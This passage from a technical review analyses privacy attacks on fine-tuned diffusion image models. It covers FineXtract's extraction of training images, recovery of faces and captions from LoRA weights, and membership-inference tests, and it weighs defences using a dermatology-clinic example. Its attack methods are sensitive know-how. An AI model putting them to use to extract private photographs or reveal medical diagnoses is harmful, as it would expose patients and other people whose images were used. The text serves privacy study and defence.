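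ε_q = ε_tuned + (w−1) · (ε_tuned − ε_base), with w = 1/λ

The attacker takes the change from the base model's prediction to the tuned model's and extends it further in the same direction to get ε_q. An ordinary sampler that uses ε_q at each step should then produce images like the private ones.

Suppose each "image" is a single number. The base model generates numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the private numbers have mean 3 and the same variance. With λ = 0.25, multiplying the two densities gives the tuned model's distribution, which is normal with variance 1 and mean 0.75, a quarter of the way from 0 to 3. The score of each distribution at x is its mean minus x. At x = 1, the base model's score is −1 and the tuned model's is −0.25. Extrapolating with w = 4 gives −0.25 + 3 × 0.75 = 2, which matches the private distribution's score of 3 − 1 = 2. The same holds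 at every x, so the sampler recovers the mean of 3.

The attacker doesn't know λ and has to guess w. In this example, w = 2 would give a mean of 1.5, and w = 8 would overshoot to 6. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that a low guidance scale pulled the output only weakly towards the private images, and a very high one made it unrealistic.

The assumption can't be exactly right for a handful of images. If q consisted of just ten photographs, it would be zero everywhere else, and so would the blend. Even the lightest tuning would then produce a model that generated only copies. The formula makes more sense for noisy latents, because noise spreads each photograph over a region. But blending two distributions and then adding noise doesn't generally give the same result as adding noise to each and then blending them, though it does in the example with equal variances. The derivation is better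 read as a reason to try extrapolation than as proof that it recovers the training set.

### Adding the caption

Most clients tune with captions, which brings in classifier-free guidance. Wu and colleagues apply the same argument again. They treat a captioned prediction as a blend of the uncaptioned distribution and the true distribution of images with that caption, with its own guidance scale w′. Combining the two blends leaves three terms. They drop the one for private images without a caption, on the assumption that the captioned distribution is much more concentrated, and arrive at

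ε = ε_tuned(c) + (w′−1) · (ε_tuned(c) − ε_base) + k · ε_base, with k = (w′−1)/w

Here ε_tuned(c) is the tuned model's prediction with the caption, and ε_base is the base model's without one. The amount of tuning enters only through the correction term k. According to the derivation, k can't be negative and would be 0.5 with w′ = 3 and λ = 0.25, but the best value in the experiments was −0.02. Wu and colleagues suggest that k and w′ interact in a way that can't be determined without knowing the true w′.

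With k this close to zero, the working attack is almost ordinary guidance, except that the uncaptioned prediction comes from the base model. *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025) makes nearly the same substitution to improve the pictures that tuned models generate. The substitution helps even when the uncaptioned prediction comes from an unrelated model. FineXtract might therefore work partly because the base model's uncaptioned predictions are better than the tuned model's, whether or not the blend assumption holds.

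One ablation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues tried guidance based on the difference between the two models' predictions, without classifier-free guidance. It did nearly as well as the full method and much better than ordinary guidance, so the change produced by tuning seems to carry most of the information.

FineXtract and ordinary guidance both take about 3.4 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, because each step of FineXtract runs two denoisers and each step of ordinary guidance runs one denoiser twice. FineXtract needs more memory, 15.8 GB instead of 12.1 GB, because it has to load both models.

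### Picking out the training images

The samples vary and most aren't copies, but if the model has memorised a photograph, several samples should come out close to it and therefore close to each other. For N₀ training images, the attacker generates 50 × N₀ samples, computes the SSCD similarity of every pair, and links pairs above a threshold. The attacker then looks for cliques, which are groups in which every image is linked to every other, and raises the threshold until there are N₀ of them. From each clique, the attacker keeps the image with the highest average similarity to the rest.

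This requires the attacker to know or guess N₀. It also gets harder as the set grows, because the time to find all the cliques can rise exponentially with the number of samples. For the dermatology clinic's 300 photographs, the attacker would have to generate 15,000 samples, which takes about 14 hours on one card, and then compare 112 million pairs. Wu and colleagues limited the search to 30 seconds at each threshold and moved on if it hadn't finished.

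Extraction kept improving as the number of generated samples rose from one to 50 per training image. FineXtract would probably still miss a photograph that the model reproduces only once in 500 samples, because a recognisable group requires several similar samples.

### How many images came out

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4. For artistic style, Wu and colleagues tuned one model for each of 20 painters, using ten paintings by each from WikiArt, an online art collection. For objects, they used the DreamBooth dataset, which has four to six photographs of each of 30 objects. They tuned every model both with DreamBooth fine-tuning and with LoRA at rank 64, for 200 steps per training image.

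They also attacked ten models that other people had posted on Hugging Face together with the training images, so the results could be checked. The models' subjects included a cat, a character from the Witcher games and Mr. Potato Head, and one model made everything look like yarn. The table gives the percentage of training images FineXtract recovered at the strict threshold (SSCD above 0.7) and the loose one (above 0.6).

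| Models | DreamBooth fine-tuning, strict | DreamBooth fine-tuning, loose | LoRA, strict | LoRA, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 painters | 6 | 22 | 1 | 5 |
| 30 objects | 25 | 45 | 4 | 18 |
| Ten public models | 13 | 38 | 2 | 11 |

Wu and colleagues say in the abstract that FineXtract extracts about 20% of the tuning data "in most cases". The six loose rates average 23% but range from 5% to 45%, and only two are close to 20%. The strict rates average 8.5%, and only objects with DreamBooth fine-tuning reach 20%. The 20% figure is therefore a fair average for loose matches, but it doesn't reliably predict the rate for any particular model.

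With the same clustering, FineXtract recovers roughly twice as many training images as ordinary guidance in most cases. On the public models tuned with DreamBooth, ordinary guidance recovers 4% of the images at the strict threshold and 20% at the loose one. Sampling from the caption without guidance recovers none.

Wu and colleagues turned off DreamBooth's prior preservation loss to simplify the experiments. Keeping it on might reduce copying, but they didn't test this.

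### DreamBooth fine-tuning against LoRA

At the strict threshold, DreamBooth fine-tuning leaks about six times as much as LoRA on both the painters and the objects. A rank-64 LoRA adapter for 100 matrices of 1,280 × 1,280 weights stores about 16 million numbers, a hundred times as many as the latents of ten paintings contain, so its size doesn't support the explanation that LoRA leaks less because it has less room to store pictures.

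The strength of the training seems more likely to matter. *Preserving Product Fidelity in Large Scale Image Recontextualization with Diffusion Models* (2025), a paper on advertising pictures, compared LoRA at ranks 1 and 64 on photographs of a desk. The rank-1 adapter learned the desk in 700 steps and the rank-64 adapter in 1,800. When the rank-1 adapter trained for 1,800 steps, it sometimes recreated the training pictures regardless of the prompt. The comparison was visual and covered only one desk, but it shows that a smaller adapter isn't always safer.

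The public models are an even weaker basis for comparing DreamBooth with LoRA. Wu and colleagues give details for six of the ten. The three DreamBooth models had five or six training images each and started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the three LoRA models had 14, 22 and 138 images and started from SDXL. Larger sets and SDXL both lower the recovery rate in the controlled tests, so they probably explain part of the difference between 38% and 11%.

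LoRA leaks less when both methods use the recommended settings. But these rates apply to attacks that generate images, and an attacker might learn more by decoding the LoRA weights directly.

### Whether a match is a copy

The recovery rates depend heavily on the threshold. At the loose threshold, nearly three-quarters of the paintings that FineXtract recovers from DreamBooth-tuned models score between 0.6 and 0.7. *SolidMark* (2025), a paper on evaluating memorisation, criticises using a single threshold because it hides how the similarities are distributed. Wu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by reporting recovery rates at two thresholds, along with the average similarity.

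The 0.7 threshold comes from research on large models trained on web images. For instance, *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses 500 prompts for which Stable Diffusion's output scores above 0.7 against a training image. The right threshold may be quite different for other models. *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (2024) found that a threshold of 0.5 often gave false positives on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs and raised it to 0.9.

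A high threshold can also miss copies. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) reports an SSCD similarity of only 0.47 for a pair of images from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty considered the pair close enough to take to court, but it would count as a failed extraction at either of FineXtract's thresholds.

In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) argue that a more basic problem with a fixed threshold is its unknown error rate, because nobody has measured how often images the model didn't memorise pass it. They instead compare each suspected image with controls.

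They tested this on 61 images that a public benchmark lists as memorised by Stable Diffusion v1.4. For each image, they took the median SSCD similarity between it and the pictures generated from its prompts. They did the same for 300 controls, which were training images the model hadn't memorised, generating 12 pictures from each caption. They count an image as memorised if its median is high enough compared with the controls' medians, using a rule that keeps the expected share of false positives among the selected images to 5%.

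This audit selects 36 of the 61 images. The benchmark's rule, which flags an image if any generated picture scores above 0.5, selects 39. Only 30 images are on both lists. The lists differ mostly because the audit uses a median, which detects images that the model copies regularly, while the benchmark uses a maximum, which also detects occasional copies. When Majhi and Bagchi calibrated the maximum against controls in the same way, it selected about 46 images.

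These results are fairly reassuring about false positives on varied web images. Of 2,365 pictures generated from control captions, only one scored above 0.5 against its own source image. False positives are harder to rule out for a tuned model, because tuning is meant to make its output resemble the client's images. A model tuned on five photographs of a teapot will generate that teapot, and some of its pictures may resemble one of the photographs even if the model hasn't stored any of them.

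Majhi and Bagchi show that the wrong controls can be misleading. When they compared each generated picture with its own source and with random images, the source was often closest simply because the caption described it. This test produced 596 false discoveries among the 2,365 controls. For FineXtract, the right controls would be paintings by the same artist, or photographs of the same object, that were not used for fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues don't report such a comparison. It would probably lower the rates for objects more than for painters, since photographs of one object resemble each other more than an artist's paintings do.

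A clinic could run this check before publishing a model. Suppose it randomly splits 600 photographs into two equal halves and tunes the model on one. It then attacks its own model and counts how many photographs in each half match an extracted image. If 30 of the tuning photographs and 4 of the unused ones match, ordinary resemblance probably explains about 4 of the 30. To see whether the difference of 26 could be due to chance, the clinic would reshuffle the labels "used" and "unused" many times and recount the matches under each label. Majhi and Bagchi prove that this kind of test has an exact error rate when the split is random, whatever measure of similarity it uses.

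For lesions, the clinic would also want a measure sensitive to small differences. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) notes that SSCD can miss fine details of layout and style, and often gives the closest candidates nearly equal scores.

Tuned models inherit what their base model has memorised. Majhi and Bagchi's audit selected 30 images for RealisticVision 5.1, a community model tuned from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 29 of them were among the 36 it had selected for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Stable Diffusion's original training data very likely included famous paintings by van Gogh and Matisse that Wu and colleagues later tuned it on, so the model may have memorised some of the "recovered" paintings before tuning. Running the same attack on the untuned model would have shown how many. An artist using FineXtract as evidence against an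 uploader would need that comparison too. An artist who already holds the painting could also use membership inference, which tests more directly whether the model was trained on it.

### Captions, base models and larger sets

Wu and colleagues studied the conditions for extraction on four of the painters, using DreamBooth fine-tuning. The loose recovery rate for these four was 35%, above the average of 22%. With ten paintings per painter, there were 40 in total, so each painting accounts for 2.5 percentage points and small differences mean little. The table gives loose recovery in per cent.

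| Base model | Caption | Ordinary guidance | FineXtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Known | 23 | 35 |
| SDXL | Known | 10 | 25 |
| AltDiffusion, a multilingual model | Known | 3 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Guessed from the weights | 8 | 15 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | None | Not applicable | 0 |

When comparing the three base models, Wu and colleagues chose the guidance scale that gave the highest similarity to the true paintings. A real attacker couldn't do this without already having the paintings, so the figures slightly overstate how well an attack would work. They also report that FineXtract beats ordinary guidance on LoRA adapters for FLUX.1, a newer generator.

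Having the caption makes the largest difference. Without it, FineXtract still generates pictures closer to the training images than plain sampling does, but none pass the threshold. Keeping the caption secret would be an easy defence if it couldn't be recovered from the weights.

The reason they do is the same one that lets a server read an image from a simple layer's gradient. In the usual setup, the first layers that tuning changes are those in cross-attention that multiply the caption's embedding e₀ by a weight matrix. Each training step changes the matrix by some vector times e₀. If every image has the same one-word caption, the total change is

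ΔW = v · e₀ᵀ

where v sums up all the steps. Multiplying ΔW by the embedding e of some other word gives v times the overlap between e₀ and e, and among embeddings of equal length the result is largest when e = e₀. The attacker searches for the word that produces the largest result.

Real captions have several words, and common optimisers don't follow this formula exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore combine about 20 layers, extract the main direction of the weights before and after tuning, and search for a short phrase that matches the difference. The search takes up to two minutes. It returned "henri paintings matisse" for the caption "art style of Fauvism henri matisse". Three-word guesses like this gave the 15% in the table, less than half the rate with the true caption.

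Longer captions were harder to recover. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the captions to a sentence, the search still found the artists' names. With captions of several sentences, it found van Gogh's name but returned unrelated words for Matisse and Leonardo. A client could use long captions as a defence, but a long caption that many users need to type is unlikely to stay secret.

SCOPE, a later system presented in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), looks for a similar trace in LoRA adapters. It uses the main input directions of the added matrices to identify what an adapter generates when its creator hasn't disclosed it. The paper also considers creators who know about the method and change their training to evade it.

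In tests with up to about 50 paintings, larger training sets lowered the average similarity between extracted and training images. By default, the number of training steps grew with the set, so the model trained on each painting about as many times regardless of set size. The lower similarity is encouraging for the clinic, but the tests used far fewer than 300 images.

Mixing different kinds of image had a less consistent effect. When Wu and colleagues trained models on five object photographs and five paintings together, FineXtract's loose recovery fell from 55% to 18%, but the models also learned the images much less well. DINO similarity, which measures how faithfully the output matches the training subjects, fell from 0.53 to 0.27. When they trained models on paintings by one, two or five artists, the average similarity fell from 0.45 to 0.39, but the recovery rate hardly changed, at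 22%, 20% and 23%. A varied collection may make copies less exact on average without protecting the images the model has memorised best.

### Defences

Wu and colleagues tested two defences that alter the training images, both standard methods for making classifiers more robust. Cutout removes a random square from each image, and RandAugment applies random changes such as stronger contrast. For the four painters, Cutout reduced loose recovery from 35% to 8%, and RandAugment reduced it to 3%.

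The model also learns the alterations. Its output contains missing squares and distorted colours, and Wu and colleagues judge most of it unusable. The measured loss of quality is surprisingly small, though. CLIP-IQA, an automatic quality score, fell from 0.525 to 0.487 with Cutout and 0.479 with RandAugment, while DINO similarity rose from 0.458 to 0.460 with Cutout and fell to 0.435 with RandAugment. These scores may not reflect a hole in the middle of a painting. A clinic that only wanted training data for a melanoma classifier might tolerate some holes, because classifiers often train on pictures altered this way, but nobody has tested whether such images would still be useful.

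The fall in recovery may also overstate the protection. An extracted photograph with a square missing scores lower when compared with the original, but it still shows the rest of the patient's skin. An attacker who obtained several versions with the square in different places could try to combine them.

Defences that work during generation, such as changing the prompt when the model seems about to copy a training image, don't help once the weights are public, because the attacker can run the model without them. Defences that select or remove training data are impractical for a client with only five or ten pictures.

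Changing the weights before publication is more promising. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes BAF, a filter for trained LoRA weights. The paper tests it by repeating one face several times in the training set, which makes the model more likely to memorise that face. The filter lowered the similarity between generated and training images at every level of repetition. However, the test used ordinary generation. FineXtract amplifies the difference between the tuned model and its base, so it might recover some of what the filter leaves behind.

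There is evidence of this problem with pruning, which removes the weights that seem responsible for a memorised image. *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) used backpropagation to find inputs that made a pruned model produce the image again. Different random starting points led to the same image. The model still contained the image, and pruning had only blocked the usual way of producing it.

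## What LoRA weights alone reveal

An attacker without the training captions can treat a LoRA adapter's weights as data and train a second network to read them. An adapter looks safer to share than a whole tuned model because the file is much smaller and because Wu and colleagues, who needed the training captions, recovered only 1 to 4% of the training images from LoRA-tuned models at the strict threshold.

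### How much a small file can hold

LoRA adds a product BA to each weight matrix and stores only the two factors, B and A. *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights* (Yao, 2024) reports that the 128 LoRA matrices for Stable Diffusion v1.4 at rank 16 contain 1.6 million numbers, about 0.2% of the denoiser's size.

That is small compared with the model but large compared with the private images. People typically tune a face adapter on three to six photographs, whose latents come to at most 98,304 numbers, so the adapter has at least 16 times as many. Even rank 1 is enough to reproduce a face. *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a public collection of about 65,000 rank-1 adapters, each of which holds at most about 100,000 numbers and makes the generator draw one particular synthetic person.

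### Turning weights back into a face

Yao's attacker has the adapter and the public base model, but not the private images or their captions. The captions contain a trigger word, a random string of letters that makes the tuned model draw the private face. An owner might therefore publish the weights and share the word only with friends, like a password.

The attack works without the word. An encoder network reads the adapter's weights and outputs an embedding of 768 numbers, which the attacker feeds to the tuned model in place of the prompt's embedding. The tuned model then generates the face. The encoder only has to produce an input that brings out what the tuned model has already learned.

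Inside the encoder, a small convolutional network turns each of the 128 matrices into a vector. CLIP's text encoder, with its main weights frozen, then processes the sequence of vectors, which helps to produce a usable prompt for the generator. The last layers output a mean and a variance, and the encoder draws the embedding from the normal distribution they define. This random draw makes the system a variational autoencoder, with the tuned diffusion model as its decoder.

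To train the encoder, the attacker tunes adapters on public photographs and minimises the usual noise-prediction loss:

L = E ‖ε − ε_Δ(z(t), t, F(Δ, s))‖²

Here Δ is an adapter, ε_Δ is the base model with that adapter added, F is the encoder and s is the number of tuning steps so far. Training changes only F. Yao also tried training the encoder to output the embedding of the original prompt, but this worked poorly. Many different embeddings make a tuned model draw the same face, so the attacker doesn't need to find the original embedding.

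The main cost is tuning the adapters. With 1,000 steps for each adapter and a new adapter for each of the encoder's 100,000 updates, the attacker would need 100 million tuning steps. Yao instead updates the encoder after every tuning step, using the unfinished adapter, which reduces the total to 100,000. A timestep embedding tells the encoder how many tuning steps the adapter has had. (This count is unrelated to the noise level t.)

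The faces came from CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 photographs of 6,217 celebrities. Yao trained the encoder on 5,000 of these people and tested it on the rest, then used a face-recognition network trained on the private photographs to check whether each generated picture showed the right person. For objects, Yao trained the encoder on ImageNet, tested it on the DreamBooth dataset, and measured DINO similarity. The table also includes the better of two earlier attacks, which search for inputs that would have produced the same change in the weights.

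| Test | Tuned model with trigger word | Yao's attack | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces recognised, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Faces recognised, Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | Not tested |
| Object similarity, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Object similarity, Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Not tested |

On these measures, the attacker does almost as well as someone who knows the trigger word. The information is spread widely through the adapter, since an encoder that read only 32 of the 128 matrices still reached 0.88 on faces.

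The result is surprisingly strong given how little data the encoder may have been trained on. In the published algorithm, each tuning run lasts about 500 steps on average, so 100,000 steps cover about 200 runs. If each run uses one person, as Yao describes, training covered at most about 200 of the 5,000 people available.

### How closely the attacker must match the client

Yao trained the attacker's and the victims' adapters with the same base model, rank, caption template and training settings. An attacker can read the rank from the file and train a new encoder to match, as Yao did for Stable Diffusion v2.1. The number of tuning steps may be harder to find out, and Yao didn't test what happens when the attacker gets it wrong.

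*Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that exact agreement isn't always necessary. The team tuned 3,900 rank-4 adapters on images of celebrities, randomly varying the learning rate, number of steps and prompt. From the weights alone, their best network predicted five attributes of the celebrity, such as facial hair, with 91.3% accuracy. It also worked on most ranks from 1 to 32 without retraining, though less well at rank 1. These attributes are much coarser than identity, so the result doesn't show that Yao's attack would tolerate the same variation.

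Their work also makes the nearly perfect results of Yao's encoder puzzling. The same adapter can be written as infinitely many pairs of matrices, because BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible r × r matrix R. A standard network given the raw matrices reached only 72.4%, while the best one was designed so that its output doesn't depend on R. Yao's encoder also takes the raw matrices but has no such design. Its convolutions may help, since replacing them with plain linear layers lowered face recognition to 0.45. An independent replication would be useful.

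Simple summaries of the weights are more sensitive to rank. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) tried to infer which of five subject areas a language model's adapter came from, using the size of its weights and their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along its main directions. Accuracy was 42%, against 20% for guessing, but the more cautious confidence interval included 20%. When trained on rank-16 adapters, the predictor classified all five rank-64 adapters as medical.

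Such summaries can still reveal the number of training images. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) estimated this number by comparing an adapter's singular values with those of 90 adapters tuned on known numbers of images. For sets of one to six images, the average error was 0.36 images. Adapters tuned on fewer images had larger weights, probably because they overfit sooner. FineXtract needs the number of training images to decide how many clusters of generated pictures to look for, so an attacker could combine the two methods. But the estimate depends on the training recipe. Flipping images during training reduced accuracy from 86% to 60% on adapters tuned on 1 to 50 images.

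### A person's face or a particular photograph

Yao counts an attack as successful if it reveals the same person or object, even if it doesn't reproduce the original photographs. The abstract's phrase "reconstruction of private images" suggests more than the experiments test. They use no copy-detection score, and the average CLIP similarity to the private photographs is 0.87, slightly below the 0.88 for ordinary pictures from the tuned model. The attacker gets a new picture of the person or object, much like one that someone who knew the trigger word could generate.

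That is still a serious leak if the person's identity was secret. An adapter tuned on one patient's face could reveal who the patient is, even if every generated picture has a new pose and background. For an actor whose face is already public, the attack reveals little except that somebody made the adapter.

The clinic's 300 lesion photographs have no single identity to recover. The encoder's training loss favours an embedding that suits all the tuning images, so the embedding would probably produce a typical lesion rather than any one patient's. One adapter per patient would be riskier, particularly if the photographs showed a tattoo. An attacker who wanted the photographs themselves could try Yao's embedding in place of the caption that FineXtract needs, but neither paper tests this combination.

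### Differential privacy against the attack

Yao tested two methods of tuning with differential privacy, DPDM and DPGM. The table gives the share of pictures in which the recognition network identified the right person.

| Privacy budget ε | Method | Tuned model with trigger word | Yao's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | DPDM | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 10 | DPGM | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 2 | DPDM | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 2 | DPGM | 0.98 | 0.91 |
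| 0.1 | DPDM | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | DPGM | 0.97 | 0.71 |

Yao concludes that no existing defence protects the images while keeping the tuned model useful. DPGM fails to stop the attack, but DPDM at ε = 2 looks like a counterexample, since the tuned model still generates a recognisable person 91% of the time and the attack almost never recovers one.

Yao's case against DPDM rests on other evidence. The tuned model's CLIP similarity to the private photographs fell from 0.88 to 0.73, about as low as in the failed earlier attacks. In the sample pictures, models tuned with DPDM on photographs of Elon Musk didn't produce his face even at ε = 10. These findings are hard to reconcile with a recognition rate of 91%. Perhaps the recognition network relies on something other than the face, but Yao doesn't explain this, so the evidence on DPDM is inconclusive. Retraining the encoder on adapters tuned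 with DPDM might also make the attack stronger, but Yao doesn't report doing so.

Recovering a face doesn't necessarily break the privacy guarantee either, if each photograph counts as a separate record. At ε = 2 per photograph, the guarantee for six photographs of the same person is only ε = 12, which allows the probability of a given result to differ by a factor of about 160,000 with and without those photographs. Hiding the person would require treating all their photographs as one record, and an adapter tuned on only that person could then learn very little.

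### Rank, repetition and captions

The evidence on LoRA is more reassuring for particular photographs. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* describes memorisation in LoRA as "relatively weak" under standard training. Its experiments add 50 images to the training set, each repeated 50 times, to produce enough memorisation to study.

*On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs from ten categories, with captions that named each photograph's category. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures that copied a training image.

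| Tuning method | 400 training images | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 5.22 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LoRA, rank 1,024 | 8.77 | 2.07 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Full fine-tuning | 46.89 | 38.79 | 20.46 | 10.67 |

Copying rises with rank, but adapter size doesn't explain why LoRA copies less than full fine-tuning. For a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix, a rank-1,024 adapter stores 2.6 million numbers, more than the matrix itself, yet LoRA at that rank copies less than a fifth as often as full fine-tuning. LoRA may learn the images differently, and it usually leaves some layers unchanged. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar limit for text. Membership inference became more successful as the rank rose to about 50 and then levelled off, even though the adapter was still much smaller than the training data.

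The clinic's set of 300 photographs is smaller than any in the table, so a rank-16 adapter might produce some copies, though probably not many. The zeros also apply only to ordinary generation. They are consistent with Wu and colleagues' extraction of images from LoRA models, since those models had a higher rank and fewer training images, and the attacker amplified the effect of tuning.

Repeated images are a greater risk. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) confirms that duplicates greatly increase memorisation and that larger datasets reduce it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), models copied most when an image and its caption were repeated together, and less when each repetition had a different caption. A clinic that includes six nearly identical photographs of one lesion, all captioned "melanoma", comes close to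 repeating image and caption together. Removing near-duplicates before tuning is a simple precaution.

Using one caption for the whole collection also reduces copying. When every caption in the ten-category experiment was "a picture", copying with 400 images fell from 5.22% to 0.08% at rank 256, and from 46.89% to 21.95% with full fine-tuning. But the clinic could then no longer request images of a particular diagnosis, which it needs to do to generate labelled training data.

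### Filtering an adapter after training

BAF, the filter proposed in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, needs only the adapter and its base model. It splits each layer's update into separate channels by singular value decomposition:

BA = Σ σᵢ · uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each channel responds to one input direction vᵢ and pushes the layer's output in one direction uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. BAF assumes that useful changes mostly reuse directions that are already important in the base model, while memorised images need unusual ones. It takes the base matrix's K strongest input and output directions, with K large enough to cover 85% of the sum of the matrix's squared singular values. A channel's score is the share of uᵢ's squared length that lies within the K output directions, multiplied by the share of vᵢ's squared length that lies within the K input directions.

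For a d × k matrix, a random channel would score K²/(dk) on average, which is 0.25 when K = 640 and the matrix is 1,280 × 1,280. A channel with shares of 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.56, while one with shares of 0.4 and 0.5 scores 0.20. The hard version of BAF keeps the first channel and deletes the second. The soft version multiplies each channel's strength by its score.

The main evidence for the assumption comes from splitting an adapter that had memorised the planted images by channel score. With only the high-scoring channels, the adapter produced pictures no closer to the planted images than the base model's. It still reproduced the planted images when it kept only the low-scoring channels, though picture quality fell.

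The next table gives the average SSCD similarity between generated and planted images. The last column shows the effect of removing duplicates before training instead of filtering afterwards.

| Training images and base model | Unfiltered | Soft filter | Hard filter | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Faces, SDXL | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
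| Pokémon, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Pokémon, SDXL | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Art, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Art, SDXL | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

The filter lowers similarity in every case, usually without harming automatic scores for visual quality. It works least well on faces with SDXL, where average similarity stays just below the strict copying threshold of 0.7, so many individual images may still exceed it. Removing duplicates works better in that case.

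For art, the average similarity stays above 0.7 even with duplicates removed, which is odd because memorisation is supposed to be weak without repetition. Either the adapters memorised some images anyway, or the captions alone bring the generated pictures close to the originals. Controls like Majhi and Bagchi's would help distinguish these explanations. The soft filter also weakens the adapter as a whole, but the main comparison doesn't include an adapter scaled down by the same amount.

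BAF was also tested, without using the training data, on 20 Civitai adapters for Flux, a newer generator. The adapters covered anime characters, celebrities and distinctive styles. Ten people compared the results with those of four other methods, and BAF came out best at suppressing the copyrighted character for all 20 adapters. In one published example, the filtered adapter kept a toy-like style but drew a visibly different character.

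That result would suit a website trying to block copyrighted characters, but not someone who made an adapter to draw their own face. If the filtered adapter still draws the face, Yao's attack could probably recover it, though the attacker might first have to retrain the encoder on filtered adapters.

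## Testing whether an image was used for tuning

Some attackers already have a photograph and want to know whether a model was tuned on it. Suppose the dermatology clinic publishes a generator tuned only on melanomas, and an insurer has a close-up of a dark spot that an applicant uploaded to a skin-check app. The picture alone may not show whether the spot was dangerous, but proof that the generator was tuned on it would reveal a melanoma diagnosis.

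The insurer needs the same photograph or a very similar one, so the most likely attackers are people and companies that have handled the photograph. Patients could also use membership inference to show that a clinic trained a model on their photographs without permission, which is why much of the research presents it as an auditing tool.

### Why the loss alone is a weak signal

The obvious test uses the training loss. Training lowers the denoiser's error on the training images, so the attacker adds noise to the photograph, has the denoiser predict that noise, and treats an unusually small error as a sign that the photograph was used for training. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) tried this on earlier diffusion models of faces and medical images. In some tests with light noise, the attack identified every training image while wrongly flagging only 1 in 10,000 of the other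 images.

It works much less well on a tuned Stable Diffusion, which already denoises unfamiliar photographs accurately. Training on a photograph may lower the model's error on it only slightly, while the error varies a great deal between pictures. A clear sky is easier to denoise than a crowd, whether or not the model trained on either. The error also depends on the random noise the attacker adds. Averaging over many noise samples removes that variation but leaves the differences between pictures.

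### Comparing the loss with and without the caption

An attacker can cancel much of the difference in difficulty by comparing a picture with itself. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference on Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Conditional Likelihood Discrepancy*, do this by changing the caption. Their attack, CLiD, measures the loss with the original caption c and again with a reduced caption c′, which may be a fragment of the original or nothing at all:

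gap = E [ ‖ε_θ(z(t), t, c′) − ε‖² − ‖ε_θ(z(t), t, c) − ε‖² ]

Both terms use the same noisy latent and the same noise. A large gap means the caption helps the denoiser a lot, and CLiD uses this as evidence that the model was trained on the image. The full attack combines several such gaps with the plain loss.

Zhai and colleagues tested the idea that a tuned model learns the link between a training image and its caption more than it learns the image alone. They tuned Stable Diffusion on MS-COCO and generated pictures from the captions of 2,500 training images and 2,500 unused ones. They compared these pictures with the real images, then repeated the comparison with shortened captions. The results supported the idea.

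They also criticise how researchers tested earlier attacks. Those attacks succeeded mainly on models trained for unrealistically many steps per image, and failed under realistic training or common data augmentation.

### Looking for an easy improvement

LoFIT, short for Local Conditional Fit, also changes the caption, but it measures how much small changes to the model's prediction can still lower the loss. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to lower its loss on each training image with that image's caption. Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026) therefore reason in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* that small changes to the prediction should lower the loss less on a training image than on an unused one.

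To test this, LoFIT takes the denoiser's prediction with the original caption and asks whether moving it slightly towards the prediction for another caption would lower the loss. It needs two quantities, the original prediction's error r and the shift δ between the two predictions:

r = ε_θ(z(t), t, c) − ε

δ = ε_θ(z(t), t, c′) − ε_θ(z(t), t, c)

If the prediction moves a distance s in the direction of δ, the loss becomes

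‖r‖² + 2sv + s², with v = (r · δ) / ‖δ‖

where r · δ is the dot product. For a very small step, s² is negligible, so the loss falls if v is negative and rises if v is positive. The LoFIT score is the average of v over several noise levels, noise draws and alternative captions. A higher score is evidence that the model trained on the image.

Suppose the noise consists of only two numbers and its true value is (1.0, 0.2) for both of the images below.

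| | Unused image | Training image |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with its own caption | (1.3, 0.6) | (1.5, 0.2) |
| Error r | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.5, 0) |
| Loss with its own caption | 0.25 | 0.25 |
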